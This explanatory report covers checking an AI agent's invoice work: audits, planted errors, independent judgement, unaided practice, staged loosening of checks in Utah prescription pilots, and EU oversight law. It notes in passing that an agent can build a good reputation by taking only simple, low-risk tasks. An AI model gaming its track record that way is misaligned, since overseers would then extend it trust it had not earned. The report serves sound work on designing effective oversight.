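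Selective referral has two weaknesses in an accounts department. It treats all errors as equally serious, but a company would want a person to check a $1 million payment even if the agent were 99% confident. It also depends on the agent being less confident when it is more likely to be wrong. The agent with the outdated purchasing policy would be confident about the $45,000 invoice, so no person would see it.

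### Auditing a random sample

Only a random sample can reveal how many errors get through in the cases that the agent handles confidently and people never see. It can also show whether reviewers who catch four errors a day are missing one or sixteen.

Suppose people review all 1,000 daily invoices, 20 of which are wrong, and an auditor rechecks 20 of the approved ones each day, or 400 in a month of 20 working days. If the reviewers catch 80% of the errors, about 0.4% of the approved invoices are wrong, and the auditor should find one or two in the month. If they catch only 20%, about 1.6% are wrong, and the auditor should find about six. One month would usually be enough to tell the two catch rates apart. At ten minutes per invoice, the audit takes 3 hours and 20 minutes a day, compared with 67 hours for the review itself.

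This works only if the auditor notices errors that the reviewer missed. The auditor therefore needs more time, shouldn't know what the reviewer decided, and has to open the current purchasing policy as well as the documents the agent used. Audits also provide the records a company needs to calibrate its agent's confidence.

The case for audits is mostly statistical. Auditing a sample of an agent's work measures common errors well but rare ones poorly, since a fraud that occurs once in 100,000 invoices will almost certainly not be in the sample. Mitchell and colleagues recommend audits, including comparisons of an agent's summaries with its raw action logs, but don't test whether audits make reviewers more careful.

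### Planting errors in real work

A random sample contains too few errors to measure how well an individual checker detects them. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a sample of 100 contains about two defects. Missing one of them changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points.

Planted test cases solve this problem. If ten reviewers each check 100 invoices a day, each sees about two real errors a day. Adding five invoices with planted errors to each reviewer's daily load yields 100 per reviewer in 20 working days, enough to measure a detection rate near 80% to within about 8 points. This adds about 5% to reviewing time, plus the work of making realistic test cases. It also raises the share of wrong invoices that reviewers see from 2% to nearly 7%. That may improve detection, because people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare.

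The company also has to make sure that nobody pays a planted invoice, for example by having the payment system hold it even if the reviewer approves it.

When a reviewer misses a planted error, Mitchell and colleagues suggest a break, a change of task or retraining. They also suggest watching for reviewers who don't take longer when an agent's work gets more complex. But they warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers may reuse the data to evaluate performance, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking well. Yin and colleagues propose tying pay to catching planted errors. This would give reviewers a reason to look for errors, but also to learn what the planted ones look like.

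Anthropic's experiment is good evidence that planting can reveal a low detection rate. No one has yet tested whether planting raises that rate among real people who review agents' work. Yin and colleagues tested this only with simulated workers.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an agent's conclusion first tend to adopt it, as the causal-inference specialists did. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues propose that reviewers record their own decision before seeing the agent's. They also suggest milder measures, such as letting reviewers choose when to see the agent's answer, or asking them at important moments what evidence would change their mind.

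This takes longer because the reviewer has to do the task. If processing an invoice from scratch takes 10 minutes, processing all 1,000 would take 167 hours a day, two and a half times as long as reviewing them. Reviewers may also dislike it. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people prefer systems that do less to prevent overreliance.

The fact-checking experiment suggests a cheaper way to use this measure. Hiding the AI's estimate on every statement lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points. But when the AI decided the confident cases, hiding its estimate on the remaining ones cost only 0.2 points, a difference that could be chance. A company could therefore ask for independent judgement on exactly the cases its agent is unsure about and lose little accuracy. (Agarwal and colleagues did not test showing people the AI's answer after they had committed to their own.)

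Independent judgement is most valuable for decisions that can't be checked against a known correct answer. Managers who rank the candidates for a ten-year supply contract before reading the agent's recommendation at least find out where their own judgement differs from the agent's.

### Regular work without AI

The other measures depend on reviewers still knowing the work. To maintain that knowledge, the World Economic Forum article cited earlier recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must fly without autopilot. It says employers should require this practice rather than rely on each worker's good intentions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating people between doing the same task with and without AI.

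There is little evidence on how much work people must do without AI to keep their skills. Models of skill loss imply a minimum share, but estimates of it vary widely. Doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study still did some examinations without AI, but their unaided detection rate fell. It is uncertain whether they lost skill, but if they did, occasional unaided work was not enough to prevent it.

Processing 40 of the 1,000 invoices from scratch would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, or about one full-time job. Trainees could do part of this work, which would restore some of the practice lost when the agent took over the easy invoices.

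### Loosening checks in stages

A company can also start with strict checks and relax them as evidence accumulates. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health writes first-time acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. The last column of the table shows what an error-free record would prove.

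| Patients | What a physician does | Error rate after a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it goes out | Below about 3% |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards | Below about 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

The percentages come from the chance of seeing no errors in n cases, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if the AI errs with probability p and the cases are independent. At an error rate of 3%, 100 cases in a row would be error-free only about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰). In general, a run of n error-free cases has a 5% chance when the error rate is about 3/n, so after such a run statisticians say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

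This is an upper limit, not an estimate. The AI may make almost no errors, but 500 clean cases can't rule out an error rate just under 0.6%, which would mean nearly 60 wrong prescriptions for every 10,000 patients. Ruling out a rate of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean cases. One error in 500 cases would raise the limit only to about 0.95%.

The rule also assumes that the physician would have noticed every error. If physicians notice a share d of them, the limit becomes

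error rate < 3 / (n × d)

With a detection rate of 50%, the limits double to 6% after 100 patients and 1.2% after 500. If physicians noticed only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands, the limits would be 22% and 4.4%. Physicians reviewing prescriptions may do far better, but a clean record can't show this, because careless reviewers also produce clean records. A few planted cases in the first stage would measure the physicians' detection rate.

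A clean record for patients in general also proves little about unusual ones. If five of the 500 patients are allergic to an ingredient and all five get correct prescriptions, the error rate for people like them could still be as high as 45%. Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic has the same problem on a larger scale. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a licensed provider has already written, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Healthesystems, a pharmacy benefits company, reports that physicians check the first 250 patients' renewals beforehand and the next 1,000 patients' afterwards, then 5–10% each month. A clean record for all 1,250 patients would put the overall error rate below 0.24%. But the pilot covers nearly 200 drugs, so there would be only about six of those patients per drug on average.

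Jarmak therefore recommends widening an agent's authority one class of action at a time, without treating success in one class as evidence that the agent can be trusted with another. Some actions would always need human approval. Tomašev and colleagues add that an agent can build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Once checks are reduced to a weekly sample, they may be slow to reveal a change. Suppose a physician checks 20 prescriptions a week (an invented figure). If an update raised the AI's error rate to 5%, the first week's sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one error. At an error rate of 1%, the chance would be only 18%. A major change to the AI is therefore a good reason to return to the first stage, especially since the old record is for a system the company no longer uses.

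The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) addresses some of the remaining risk. It makes the company responsible for monitoring the service and bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical harm from the AI's outputs. The company therefore still has a financial reason to look for errors after the physicians' checks become less frequent. The agreement lasts twelve months and states that it is not an endorsement by the state.

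### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise the Act, overseers must be able to notice anomalies, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and override or disregard them. These duties don't apply yet because they were postponed by an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date for systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, such as in employment, education or law enforcement. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, the political deal behind the amendment set the date at 2 August 2028, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*. An agent that screens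 job applicants would be covered, but one that pays suppliers probably wouldn't.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person, such as refusing someone a loan. A company can't avoid the restriction by having an employee click "approve". According to the World Economic Forum article, regulators expect the reviewer to have the power to reverse the decision and enough knowledge to assess the evidence behind it.

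In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that rules like these can do harm. People often can't do what the rules expect of them, so the rules create false reassurance. They make it acceptable to use a flawed system because a person is supposedly there to correct it, and they shift blame from the agencies and developers responsible to the staff who operate it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting one.

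Defenders of oversight rules can reply that without such rules a reviewer may have no power to object. A reviewer who asks for ten more minutes per case is in a stronger position if the law requires the review to be meaningful. To give reviewers that power, Passi and Singh say, an organisation should decide in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its access, demand a rerun or contest a result, and it should treat this work as part of the job, with time and training for it. It should also secure access to the agent's logs before buying the agent, so that an investigation doesn't depend on the seller's goodwill.

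Green's objection is strongest against a rule that a company can satisfy by naming a reviewer. The reply is convincing only if the rule ensures that reviewers have the time and authority that Passi and Singh describe. Even a reviewer with plenty of both may catch few errors, so Green is right to ask for evidence. Planting errors for reviewers to find would be a practical way to provide it. A regulator could ask for a measured detection rate before a system goes into use and every year after that, although it would have to check that the planted errors weren't too easy.

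### The invoice process with these checks combined

Suppose the accounts department lets its agent pay most invoices from known suppliers within fixed limits. People do the rest of the work listed in the table, spending ten minutes on each invoice.

| Work for people | Invoices a day | Hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| Approve payments to new suppliers, changed bank details and large payments | 50 | 8.3 |
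| Decide the cases the agent is unsure about, before seeing its answer | 50 | 8.3 |
| Process randomly chosen invoices from scratch | 40 | 6.7 |
| Judge planted errors | 5 | 0.8 |
| Total | 145 | 24.2 |

This takes about four people instead of ten. If 14 of the day's 20 errors are among the first 100 invoices and people catch 80% of those, about three of them escape. Nearly all of the other six escape too, for a total of eight or nine a day. Ten attentive reviewers who checked everything and caught 80% would let only four through. At $300 per error and $30 an hour, the extra errors would cost slightly more than the company saves on wages. But if the ten reviewers caught only half of the errors, ten would escape, and the new arrangement would be both cheaper and safer. The company needs to know its reviewers' detection rate before it can choose. (The limits may tip the balance, because most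 of the errors that escape under the new arrangement would be small payments to known suppliers, which are the easiest to recover.)

The measures also conflict with each other. People who see only the hard cases lose the routine invoices from which they learned what a normal one looks like. The randomly chosen invoices restore some of that practice, and they can also serve as the audit if the clerk doesn't see the agent's answer until the end. But beginners benefit most from the practice, and the audit needs the most accurate person available. If a trainee overlooks the same error as the agent, the audit misses it. One solution is to have a senior reviewer recheck all the invoices on which the trainee and the agent differ and some of those on which they agree, though this takes more senior time.

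Planted errors create a similar conflict. If the company plants them only among the doubtful cases, where reviewers expect trouble, it will overestimate how many errors reviewers catch elsewhere. Planting some among the routine invoices gives a fairer measure, but this works only if people still process routine invoices.

The conflict is likely to get worse as the agent improves. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 40 random invoices would contain an error about once every 25 working days, and a manager looking for savings would see someone working full time who hardly ever finds one. If the company cuts that job, its staff lose their routine practice, and the company loses its audit and its best chance of noticing that the agent has got worse. The company could decide in advance on a minimum number of invoices for people to handle unaided, and keep to it however few errors they find.
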